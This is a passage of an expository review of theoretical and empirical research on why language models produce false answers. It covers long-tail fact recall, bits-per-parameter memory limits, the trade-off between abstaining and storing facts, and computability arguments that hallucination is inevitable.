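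The bound holds for any algorithm because the proof treats learning as a message between two people. Alice sees the training examples and sends Bob one message, which stands for the trained model. Bob sees only the message and a test opening, and has to predict the next bit. If he could do this reliably wherever the opening stopped, his predictions would reveal Alice's copy bit by bit, so her message would have to contain nearly all of it. The proof doesn't restrict how she writes the message, so a different network design or training method wouldn't help.

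With more data, a learner could compare several copies of a document and discard the noise. The proof also assumes that documents have nothing in common, which is untrue of real text. Brown and colleagues expect weaker versions of the result to hold without that assumption.

### How accuracy rises with frequency

The theorems concern idealised learners, so researchers have also measured how often real language models know facts of different rarity. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), answered about 25% of trivia questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.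 In a hand check of 300 questions, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer, so these counts overstate how often the training data states the facts.

Kandpal and colleagues give good evidence that the number of training documents relevant to a question itself affects a model's accuracy. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions, and accuracy fell most on questions that had originally had many. Questions about rare facts also don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rarest ones.

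In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) used Wikipedia page views as a measure of rarity that is easier to obtain. Their dataset, PopQA, has 14,000 questions. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and a version of GPT-3 got 19%. Larger models improved mainly on popular subjects. For some types of question, accuracy was only weakly linked to popularity, partly because models could guess a person's nationality from the name, or answer "red" whenever the question asked for a colour.

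Both teams doubted that larger models would solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on rare questions. Later models have improved more than that forecast implied. GPT-3 got 35% on PopQA as a whole in 2022, whereas *DECK* (2026) reports 69.6% for GPT-4o and 38.3% for Llama-3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) sorts obscure questions into seven tiers by which models could answer them. GPT-5.5 got 67% in the sixth tier, which contains questions that a leading open model with a trillion parameters had failed. In the hardest tier, the best models reached only 22–28%.

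Newer studies also find that models are more accurate on facts that appear more often in their training text. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a small open model whose training text is public, and found that accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty training documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Pythia-12B rose both with mentions of the subject and with mentions of the particular name used for it. *LMEnt* (2025) found the same general trend in a model with a billion parameters, but frequency alone didn't determine which facts the model learned and forgot. When a fact first appeared in training may also have mattered.

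Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, checked over 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. They found that recall rises along an S-shaped curve as the model gets larger or the topic gets more common. Together, the two factors explained 60% of the variation across 16 models from four families, and 74–94% within single families. An invented reference on an obscure topic is therefore roughly what we should expect from a small model, even if it has no aim of deceiving the user.

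### Missing from the model, or hard to retrieve

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models had encoded rare facts at rates close to those for popular ones, but were much worse at recalling the rare ones without first working through intermediate steps. For these models, the result challenges the usual reading of the studies from 2022, that low accuracy on rare facts reflects a failure to store them.

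Smaller models may be different. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined cases in which Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model were at least 95% confident in a wrong answer about an obscure subject. The start of the right answer typically ranked 42nd among the possible continuations for Mistral and 16th for Qwen, and in over a third of cases it was outside the top 100. This is consistent with missing knowledge but doesn't prove it, because a failure of recall could also rank the right answer that low. The distinction doesn't matter for Feldman's theorem, in which a fact counts as fitted only if the model gives the right answer.

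### Knowing less and saying less

Neither Feldman nor Brown and colleagues let the learner abstain. It must produce a label or a bit for every input, and the theorems concern how often that output is wrong. In the birthday example, the best learner lacks the answer to 68% of future questions, but it gives false answers to them only if it has to name a date each time. The theorems therefore limit how many questions a model can answer correctly, but they don't show that it must answer the rest.

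Most of the accuracy figures have the same limitation, because they count an abstention as a failure to know. Li's scores for Anthropic's Claude Opus fell from 73.5% for version 4.6 to 61.9% for version 4.8, a drop Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals rather than to lost knowledge.

Two studies scored what models wrote about a subject instead of single answers. Their results suggest that rarity can make what a model writes less factual, or can mainly reduce how much it recalls. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5's factuality scores were 0.74–0.88 for well-known subjects and 0.50–0.63 for obscure ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 recalled 39% of the facts about the most popular subjects and 24% of those about the least popular, but the share of its claims that were correct barely changed, at 79% and 76%.

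## The argument that limited memory produces confident errors

Feldman's theorem shows that an accurate learner has to store arbitrary facts, but it does not cover how many a model can store. A language model has a fixed number of parameters, so its memory is finite. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, prove that when memory is limited, the best use of it gives some falsehoods exactly the same confidence as facts. Their result holds even if the model has seen every fact in training and can abstain.

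### Why birthdays don't compress

One bit of information settles a question with two equally likely answers, two bits settle a question with four, and so on. A birthday can fall on any of 365 days, so it costs log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits. (Births aren't spread quite evenly over the year, but exploiting that would save only a small fraction of a bit.)

Patterns take much less memory than unrelated facts, because one rule can cover thousands of cases. No rule covers the birthdays of 1,000 strangers, which can come in 365¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. A memory of B bits has only 2ᴮ states. With fewer than about 8,500 bits, there are more combinations than states, so at least two combinations must share a state. The model will then give the same answers in both cases and be wrong in at least one of them. This holds for every network design and training method.

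Li calls such facts incompressible and gives the founding years of institutions as an example. A model may be able to work out that a university was founded between 1500 and 2025, but picking the right year out of roughly 500 still takes about 9 bits.

### How much a model can hold

To measure capacity in *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented up to 10 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Apart from the name, each person's details came to 47.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li turned the details into short biographies with varied wording and trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on them. They then used the probability that a trained model gave to the correct details to calculate the least information the model must contain.

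When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. This capacity hardly changed with the depth, width or design of the network. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training made no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 235 million birthdays if it stored nothing else, including the grammar needed to state them. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a sufficiently trained model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

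Real training falls well short of these conditions. When each fact appeared only 100 times, capacity dropped to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token, as a website's name might mark its pages, reduced that factor to 2, so much of the loss was avoidable.

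In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured something different and got a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on sequences of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, so a sequence takes 704 bits to write down. A model that partly remembers a sequence makes it possible to write it down in fewer bits, and they counted the bits saved as the model's memory of it. As they enlarged the dataset, the total saving grew and then levelled off, and they took the plateau as the model's capacity. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

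The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter differ because they measure different things. The higher figure comes from random sequences, which have no grammar to learn, and counts any trace of a sequence, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only facts that their models had picked out of varied prose. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used another set-up and reported only about 0.8 bits per parameter for random labels. A model's capacity therefore depends on what it has to store and how it learns it, and any single figure is accurate only to within a factor of a few.

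Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute that a model's capacity is proportional to its size. They looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could learn every fact in a random set, showing it each fact up to 40,000 times and searching extensively for good training settings. For sets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They attribute the less favourable results of earlier studies to short training and poorly tuned settings.

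However, their parameter count leaves out the embedding table, which holds a separate list of numbers for every name and grew with the number of facts in their experiments. The argument about shared states shows that the total storage for random facts can't grow only logarithmically, so much of it is presumably in the table. A commercial model's vocabulary doesn't gain an entry for each new person in its training text, so its embedding table can't grow in the same way.

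### Estimating a model's size from what it knows

Li used this reasoning in reverse, with knowledge probes that estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. If obscure facts take up a fixed amount of room, a model that knows more of them should have more parameters. Li asked open models 1,400 questions and fitted a line to the results from 93 models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size, and size explained 91% of the variation in accuracy.

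The resulting estimates are rough. Li's best guess for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) checked an earlier version in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the scoring inflated the results of small models and that about 10% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems substantially reduced the estimates for the leading models. Sturb and LawrenceC still considered the core idea sound, and Li has since changed the scoring and removed faulty questions.

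The more useful result for the argument about memory is that accuracy at a given model size barely changed between September 2023 and June 2026. It rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the same kind of comparison, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points a month. Developers have evidently found ways to fit more reasoning ability into a model of a given size, but not more obscure facts, as one would expect if facts don't compress. This doesn't prove that the models' memory is full, because accuracy on obscure facts also depends on how often the training text mentions them.

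### Recognising facts as membership testing

Guo and Li consider what a model should do when it can't store everything. They start with a universe of plausible statements, such as every possible pairing of a name with a date. A small fraction of these statements, chosen at random, are facts. After training, the model scores each statement it receives from 0 to 1 for how likely the statement is to be a fact.

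Computer scientists call this membership testing and have long used Bloom filters for it. A Bloom filter is a data structure that checks whether an item is on a list without storing the list. This saves space, but the filter occasionally accepts an item that isn't on the list.

Guo and Li study an easier task than models face in practice, in which training covers every fact and any other statement counts as false. Kalai and colleagues' theorem depends on facts missing from the training data, but none are missing in Guo and Li's task, so a model with enough memory would make no errors.

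Suppose a model must accept every fact but may also accept 1% of the non-facts. If it is asked about every statement in the universe, the statements it accepts will include all the facts and make up about a hundredth of the universe. This cuts the number of candidates for each fact by a factor of 100, so the model's answers supply log₂ 100, or about 6.6, bits of information per fact. The answers can't contain more information than the model has stored, so its memory must hold at least 6.6 bits per fact.

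The general version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution, P, differs from another, Q:

> KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over x of P(x) × log₂(P(x) ÷ Q(x))

It is the average number of bits of evidence that an observation drawn from P gives in favour of P over Q. Here P is the distribution of the model's scores on facts, and Q is the distribution of its scores on non-facts. If the model scores both alike, the divergence is zero, and so is the memory needed. Guo and Li's theorem is:

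> memory per fact ≥ the smallest KL(scores on facts ‖ scores on non-facts) that the permitted errors allow

The bound applies in the limit where facts' share of all plausible statements approaches zero, and Guo and Li show that it is achievable in that limit.

If the model may also forget 10% of the facts, it accepts a fact with probability 0.9 and a non-fact with probability 0.01. The cost falls from 6.6 bits to

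> 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.01) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.99) = 5.84 − 0.33 = 5.5 bits

The same formula gives the cost of other combinations, in bits per fact:

| Non-facts accepted | No facts forgotten | 10% of facts forgotten | 50% of facts forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.1% | 10.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |

If a model must accept every fact, making it accept non-facts a tenth as often takes another 3.3 bits of memory per fact. If there are infinitely many possible statements, a model would need infinite memory to reject every non-fact, unless it also rejected every fact.

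### Why the errors come with full confidence

Guo and Li prove that when a model is short of memory, neither forgetting some facts nor hedging by giving many statements a middling score is the best policy under log loss, the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining.

The best policy gives every fact the same high score. It gives most non-facts a score of zero, and it gives the rest exactly the same score as the facts. The share of non-facts in this last group, q, depends only on the memory available:

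> q = 2 to the power −(bits of memory per fact)

With 2 bits per fact, a quarter of all non-facts get the facts' score. With 6.6 bits, 1% do.

If the model can distinguish a non-fact from the facts, it should score it zero, since any higher score adds to the penalty. If it can't distinguish them, it has to give both the same score. Lowering that shared score would reduce the penalty on the non-facts but increase it on every fact. Forgetting a fact altogether, which means scoring it zero, would be worse still, because the penalty for that is infinite.

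The best shared score depends on how much weight training gives to each kind of error. With equal weights, it is 1 ÷ (1 + q), which is 0.8 with 2 bits of memory per fact and 0.99 with 6.6 bits. Extra memory therefore makes confident errors rarer but the remaining ones more confident. The score can also be calibrated. For example, on a test in which half the statements were facts, four-fifths of the statements scored 0.8 would be true.

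Raising the score required for an answer does not help, because any cutoff low enough to accept the facts also accepts the non-facts with the same scores. The memory bound also limits more elaborate checks that use only what the model has stored, because it applies to every method of making a decision from a memory and a statement.

When an optimal model with limited memory accepts a non-fact, nothing in its score indicates that the statement is false, so the error isn't a knowing falsehood, however confident it sounds. Experiments on self-knowledge can test whether real models have usable information about the limits of their knowledge.

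### Random strings and book numbers

Guo and Li tested the prediction on small transformers trained from scratch. The facts were 15,145 random strings of 15 letters, and any other string of 15 letters was a non-fact. The networks had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters, so the middle one had exactly one parameter per fact. In each of 30,000 rounds, each network trained on all the facts and an equal number of new non-facts.

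As predicted, most non-facts got low scores, but some got scores as high as the facts. The theorem gives every fact the same score, but the measured scores were less uniform, and the scores of both groups spread out when training gave facts little weight. For the middle network, the measured divergence was about 12% above the theoretical minimum for its error rates.

The middle network stored close to 2 bits per parameter, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. At 2 bits per string, even an optimal network would give a quarter of non-facts the same score as the facts. Telling the 15,145 strings apart from all others without error would take about 58 bits per string.

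In a second experiment, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained open model with 2 billion parameters. They used LoRA, a method that saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of added ones, known as an adapter. One set of facts was 10,000 random 13-digit numbers, and another was 10,000 real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books, from the Open Library catalogue. Guo and Li made false ISBNs by taking the first four digits of real ones, picking the next eight at random and computing the correct check digit.

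Across twelve runs, the divergence was 14–22% above the theoretical minimum, and the results for ISBNs fell on the same line as those for random numbers. Guo and Li conclude that pretraining made learning faster without improving the final trade-off. That conclusion may depend on how they built the false ISBNs, which had valid prefixes and check digits, so learning the format of an ISBN would have helped little in identifying them. False statements in ordinary conversation, by contrast, often conflict with something else a model has learned.

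### What it costs to abstain on the right questions

Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows for an uncalibrated model that answers only what it has learned. Guo and Li's theorem quantifies the memory such a model needs. A model that stored just 8.5 bits for each person it had read about could return the right date for each of them, but it would have no memory left to record who they are. It would therefore return a date just as readily for someone it had never read about.

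Each person has 364 wrong dates, so a model that accepts 1% of non-facts would accept 3.6 wrong dates per person on average. To bring this down to 0.01 per person, it must accept only one wrong date in 36,400, which takes log₂ 36,400, or about 15 bits. This is roughly the sum of 8.5 bits for the date and 6.6 bits for recognising the person.

At 2 bits per parameter, the billion-parameter model could then hold about 132 million birthdays instead of 235 million. Abstaining on 99% of strangers would reduce the number of birthdays it can hold by more than 40%.

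The figure of 15 bits applies when the model may be asked about far more strangers than people it has read about. If every question were about someone in its training data, the model would never need to abstain, and 8.5 bits per person would be enough. Guo and Li's formula for denser facts gives a higher figure in that case, about 9.9 bits, because it is derived for facts scattered at random over all pairings of names and dates, without the constraint that everyone has exactly one birthday.

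OpenAI claims that false answers aren't inevitable, because a model can abstain. That claim still holds under this result, but a model with limited memory can't abstain on all the questions it would get wrong and only those. To give fewer false answers, it has to withhold more true ones or store fewer facts. The remaining errors are therefore irreducible in the sense used here.

The reward still determines the balance between missing facts and accepting non-facts. When Guo and Li increased the weight on accepting facts, their networks missed fewer facts but accepted many more non-facts and stored less information per fact. Guo and Li therefore suggest emphasizing the rejection of non-facts more in training, which could increase the memory that a model uses to distinguish facts from non-facts.

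Li's results may include an example of the trade-off in commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, refused 15% of the questions in the fifth of the seven difficulty tiers. Its successor, Sonnet 4, refused 85%, and overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. As with Claude Opus, Li suspects that refusals changed more than knowledge did, although the data can't confirm this.

But memory can't be the main reason models differ in how often they guess. On the three hardest tiers, when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini didn't answer correctly, they gave a wrong answer 98–99% of the time and refused the rest. For the small versions of GPT-5, the figure was 3–4%. Small models can evidently abstain on most of what they don't know, so a large share of GPT-4.1's false answers probably came from incentives to guess. The theorem applies to the errors that remain when a model is trying to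 abstain where it should.

### How far the assumptions hold

The theorem requires facts to be rare among plausible statements. To test how much this matters, Guo and Li trained networks in universes where 0.3%, 3% or 30% of statements were facts. Confident errors appeared in all of them. The measured divergence was 12–20% above the theoretical minimum at the two lower densities and 40–45% above it at 30%. The prediction therefore holds even when facts aren't extremely rare, though it becomes less exact when they are common.

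The argument also requires the facts to be random. This is reasonable for birthdays and phone numbers, but many facts are partly predictable from others, and these take less memory to store. A model can reject a false statement that doesn't fit a pattern it has learned, even if it has stored nothing about that specific statement.

The argument's most doubtful assumption is that memory is the limiting factor. The model with a billion parameters could hold 132 million birthdays, far more than most users will ever ask about, and still recognise most strangers. Guo and Li reply that the memory available for arbitrary facts is much smaller than the parameter count implies. Grammar, reasoning and other general patterns use the same memory, and training favours them because they improve predictions across much more text. Common training methods also make a model less likely to memorise its data.

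The evidence offered for this argument includes an experiment by Pan and colleagues, who trained models on 400,000 synthetic profiles. On people who appeared only four times, a model with about 253 million parameters was about 40% accurate, and one with 7.2 million invented nearly everything. But the larger model should have had more than enough capacity. If each profile held as much information as one of Allen-Zhu and Li's, all 400,000 would come to about 19 million bits, while the model could hold about 500 million at 2 bits per parameter. It probably failed because four appearances were too few to learn from, and more repetition might have fixed this.

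The fine-tuning experiment raises the same doubt. Guo and Li attribute their adapters' low storage, only 0.17–0.27 bits per added parameter, to the limits of LoRA. But *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2 bits per parameter, possibly an underestimate, for an adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which is from the same family as Guo and Li's model and slightly smaller. At that rate, Guo and Li's larger adapter would have had about 42 bits for each of its 10,000 random numbers, more than the roughly 31 bits per number needed to pick them out perfectly from all 10 trillion possible numbers.

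The two adapters differed in more than size, so this comparison isn't conclusive. But Guo and Li trained theirs for 80 passes through the facts, far fewer than the 1,000 exposures that Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed to reach full capacity. The theorem correctly describes the trade-off for whatever amount of information a model has stored. That amount depends on training as well as the model's size, so some errors that look irreducible could disappear if the developer trained the model longer on the same facts.

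### What changes when a model can look things up

The theorem assumes that the model answers from its own parameters. Guo and Li note that memory is no longer the limiting factor when the model can use a search tool or database. Outside storage is also much cheaper than storage in parameters. At 30 bytes per entry, the names and birthdays of 8 billion people would take up 240 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

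A model that looks up every birthday needs neither the 6.6 bits of memory for recognising a person nor the 8.5 bits for the date. A model that searches only when it is unsure saves less memory, because it still has to use some to recognise which questions it can answer. It will also skip the search for anyone it wrongly recognises.

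## The argument that every language model must produce falsehoods

The limits derived from rare facts and from memory depend on how much data a model has seen and how much it can store. Some researchers make the stronger claim that every language model must produce falsehoods, no matter how much data or memory it has. They base this on the theory of computation, the range of things a model can say, and the design of the transformer.

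### A truth built to defeat the model

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computer program that takes a question and returns an answer. They assume that every question has exactly one right answer, and they call the function that maps questions to right answers the ground truth. By their definition, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question wrongly. They ask whether a single training procedure could prevent this for every possible ground truth.

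The argument that every language model must produce falsehoods uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. We can list all the models in some class, at every stage of training, as model 0, model 1, model 2 and so on, and list all possible questions in the same way. We then define a ground truth in which the correct answer to question 0 differs from model 0's answer, the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once.

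A small change to the argument produces far more errors. If the right answer to question 100 differs from the answers of models 0 through 100, and the same pattern holds for every other question, then model 100 is wrong on question 100 and every question after it. Xu and colleagues conclude that changing a model's design, training data or prompt cannot eliminate false answers.

The proof constructs the ground truth from the models' own answers. It shows that every model errs in some possible world, which may not be ours. The ground truth is computable, so some other program answers every question in that world correctly. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, object that this definition of hallucination makes impossibility much easier to prove. If every sequence of 0s and 1s is allowed, for example, a model can't determine the next digit from the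 earlier ones.

The actual world also contains kinds of question that no program can always answer correctly. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use this in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* to show that a model that answers every such question with yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong on only finitely many, a programmer could store the right answers to those and use the model for the rest, which would solve a problem that Turing proved unsolvable.

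Mohsin and colleagues consider this practically relevant because users do ask whether a loop in their code will end. But the proof doesn't show how many of the loops that people actually write are among the errors. (Their restatement of the diagonal argument also contains a slip. The formula that picks which model to contradict on question k is k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so it guarantees only one error per model. The construction by Xu and colleagues does give infinitely many.)

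### Answering only what one can answer

A program could run the user's code for a million steps, reply "it stops" if the code stops in that time, and otherwise reply "I don't know". It would never give a false answer, but it would leave many questions unanswered. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) therefore restates the limit as a trade-off between avoiding errors and guaranteeing answers to a wide range of questions.

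The database and calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe apply the same policy to everyday questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold or the sum 3 + 8. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers makes no errors, but they add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong in some formal world. The calculator answers such questions, but it would be wrong about 3 + 8 only in a world where the sum wasn't 11.

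Xu and colleagues count "I don't know" as an error whenever it differs from the one right answer. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) rejects this definition and concludes that a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable wrong answers by abstaining. Xu and colleagues exclude models that can consult a search engine or database from their argument, because these models receive information about the ground truth from outside their training examples.

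Knowing when to abstain can be hard. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes a theorem by Bastounis and colleagues about systems that reason consistently, meaning they treat different wordings of the same question alike. If such a system always answers, it will be wrong infinitely often on some classes of problem, including one in basic arithmetic. It can avoid this only by computing when to say "I don't know", and no boundary fixed in advance is enough. The paper doesn't apply the theorem directly to language models, because it doesn't claim that current ones are consistent in this sense.

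### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its users will see an error only about once in every million questions they ask.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, formalize and prove this observation. For any ground truth and any distribution of questions, enough correct training data can make the probability of a false answer as small as one likes. This is compatible with the diagonal argument, which they strengthen by proving that there is a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often.

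Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores every question in the training data with its answer and returns a blank for anything else. They want to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors people actually see, which must come from the data or the algorithm. They don't recommend the program for practical use. The amount of data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible strings of 20 characters, and the program can't infer one answer from another.

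Rote Memorizer correctly answers every question it has seen and leaves the rest blank. If blanks count as errors, its error rate is the missing mass, which is the probability that a new question is one it has not seen. The share of training questions that appear exactly once estimates this probability. Suzuki and colleagues let the training data grow until the missing mass is negligible, whereas the singleton theorem concerns the data a developer already has. If blanks count as abstentions, Rote Memorizer never errs, and it is the question-and-answer database that Kalai and colleagues describe.

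### Valid output against full coverage

A separate argument concerns how much a model can say. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) studies a game in which an adversary picks a "language", meaning an infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates. The set might contain all true sentences. The adversary reveals strings from the set one at a time but never gives an example of a string outside it. After each one, a generator must produce a new string from the set. The generator succeeds if it eventually stops making errors.

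Suppose the candidates are the set of all integers and, for every k, the set of all integers from −k upwards. A generator that always adds one to the largest number it has seen will never be wrong, whichever set the adversary picked, but it will never produce a number below those it has seen. If the lowest so far is −7, covering all the integers requires producing −8, −9 and everything below, which are all errors if the adversary picked the integers from −7 upwards. Seeing −8 next would rule out that set, but the adversary could still have picked the integers from −8 upwards, which would make −9 an error.

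Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a generator can succeed for every list of candidates that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because E. Mark Gold had shown in 1967 that it is impossible in general to work out which candidate the adversary picked. Early on, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator produces strings outside the set, which they compare to hallucination. It stops doing so by narrowing its output, and may later cover only a thin part of the set. This resembles mode collapse, a fault in which a model keeps producing the same few kinds of output.

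Kalavasis and colleagues prove that, for most interesting lists of candidates, no generator can eventually produce every unseen member of the set and nothing else. If one could, an observer could work out which candidate the adversary picked by checking which strings the generator can produce, and for these lists that is impossible. The proof covers any system that writes one token at a time, even if it can also run code or call another model. The result still holds if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of valid strings, provided that its range of outputs eventually stops changing.

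The result therefore applies to generators that must cover everything, or nearly everything. As Kalavasis and colleagues point out, a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never makes an error. Much more useful generators can also avoid errors. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) builds on Kleinberg and Wei's earlier proof that a generator can always become error-free and still cover half of the set, counted along a fixed ordering. Half is the best possible guarantee, because strings the adversary has already shown don't count toward the generator's coverage.

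Kleinberg and Wei's new result is that, for some lists of candidates, every generator that eventually stops making errors must leave arbitrarily large regions of the set thinly covered. Gaps can grow without limit even when the share missing is close to zero. This happens if we remove from the whole numbers a run of 11 starting at 1,024, a run of 21 starting at 1,048,576, and ever longer runs further on. A chatbot with such a gap might have little to say on a whole topic, but the gap would not make its output false.

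The limit also depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. If the generator in the integer game has seen −7 and then learns that −8 is outside the set, it can identify the set the adversary picked. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with enough valid and invalid examples, a generator can combine validity with full coverage for every list that can be numbered. They take this as theoretical support for human feedback in post-training, which can give a model examples of wrong answers as well as right ones.

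Few users need an assistant that could produce every true sentence. When a model declines to give a stranger's birthday, it leaves out a true sentence, but most people would prefer that to a made-up date.

### A model without access to the world

Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute falsehoods to the transformer architecture itself. They regard it as a "coherence engine" that learns which words occur together but nothing about what the words refer to. It places "Socrates" near "Plato" and "Athens" because they appear in the same texts. When the training text barely covers a subject, such as an obscure scholar's life, the model fills the gap with plausible detail. They argue that it can't detect that it is doing so because missing information and a rare pattern both produce only a weak statistical signal.

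On this account, the model produces "I don't know" as it does any other phrase, in contexts that resemble those where it learned the phrase. Rewards can make the phrase more common but can't give the model a concept of the unknown. The account also implies that the model couldn't knowingly give a false answer, since it would represent nothing as true.

Ackermann and Emanuilov support this with experiments on a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and makes the model abstain if the check fails. They tested it on questions about US rivers and about philosophers. Every answer the oracle let through was correct, and its performance varied by less than 2% between the two subjects. Without the oracle, the model still gave false answers even when prompting or fine-tuning had given it the option to abstain.

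The perfect score follows from the design, because a gate that passes only answers confirmed by an accurate database would block every false answer even if the generator picked rivers at random. The experiment shows that an external check is sufficient where a good database exists, which Kalai and colleagues would presumably accept, but not that such a check is necessary.

The argument from the transformer's design is also weaker than it looks. A transformer must always output something, but that output can be "I don't know." A model may need only a weak statistical signal to abstain on arbitrary facts. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, the model has no precedent for any particular date and doesn't know the right one. In OpenAI's comparison, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained far more often than o4-mini, with nearly the same accuracy. The transformer's design might explain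 some of the newer model's remaining errors, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two models.

### Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK"

A persistent error caused by the limits of one kind of model can look like a limit of the technology. DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Kalai and colleagues found that Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 7. The way language models receive text could explain this. They receive it as tokens, and this word may arrive as D, EEP, SEE and K, so the model never receives most of its letters separately.

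DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model as V3, but R1 counts letters reliably because it first spells the word out, which turns the tokens into separate letters. V3 couldn't do this in its answer because the prompt asked for only the number.

Kalai and colleagues class this as a poor-model error, and they prove a lower bound for such errors. For multiple-choice questions with one right answer, C options and no possibility of abstaining, it is:

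> error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × lowest misclassification rate within the model family

A model family is every model that a given design can produce, whatever its parameters. With two options, a family that can't tell valid answers from errors better than chance has a misclassification rate of 0.5, and the lower bound on its error rate is 50%. The bound is smaller for a family that can tell them apart better, even with the same training data.

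V3's miscount therefore came from neither a fundamental limit nor an incentive to guess. A heavier penalty for errors might have made V3 abstain, but wouldn't have made it count correctly.

Writing out more steps doesn't remove every limit. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing all strings of a given length made from two characters. There are more than a million strings of length 20, and each extra character doubles the number, so a model with limited time can't finish the list once the strings are long enough. Their definition counts this as hallucination, but an unfinished list may contain nothing false. Kalai and colleagues discuss a similar case, decrypting a coded message, which may be too hard for any model. "I don't know" is then a valid response.

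### Worst cases and rates

Suppose a developer finds that a model gets 20% of birthday questions wrong and wants to know whether this was avoidable. The diagonal argument guarantees an error in some possible world, and the halting problem guarantees errors about some programs, but neither implies that the model will get any birthday wrong. Both results apply to every computer program, including those with no aims, so they can't help show whether a model is misaligned.

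The trade-off between validity and coverage doesn't predict the 20% either. Kalavasis and colleagues contrast their work with Kalai and Vempala's, which derives a minimum error rate from assumptions about the data and calibration. Kalavasis and colleagues instead ask whether a generator can combine full coverage with error-free output. Ackermann and Emanuilov predict that errors will occur where training text is sparse, but not how many there will be. The singleton theorem predicts errors in the same places.

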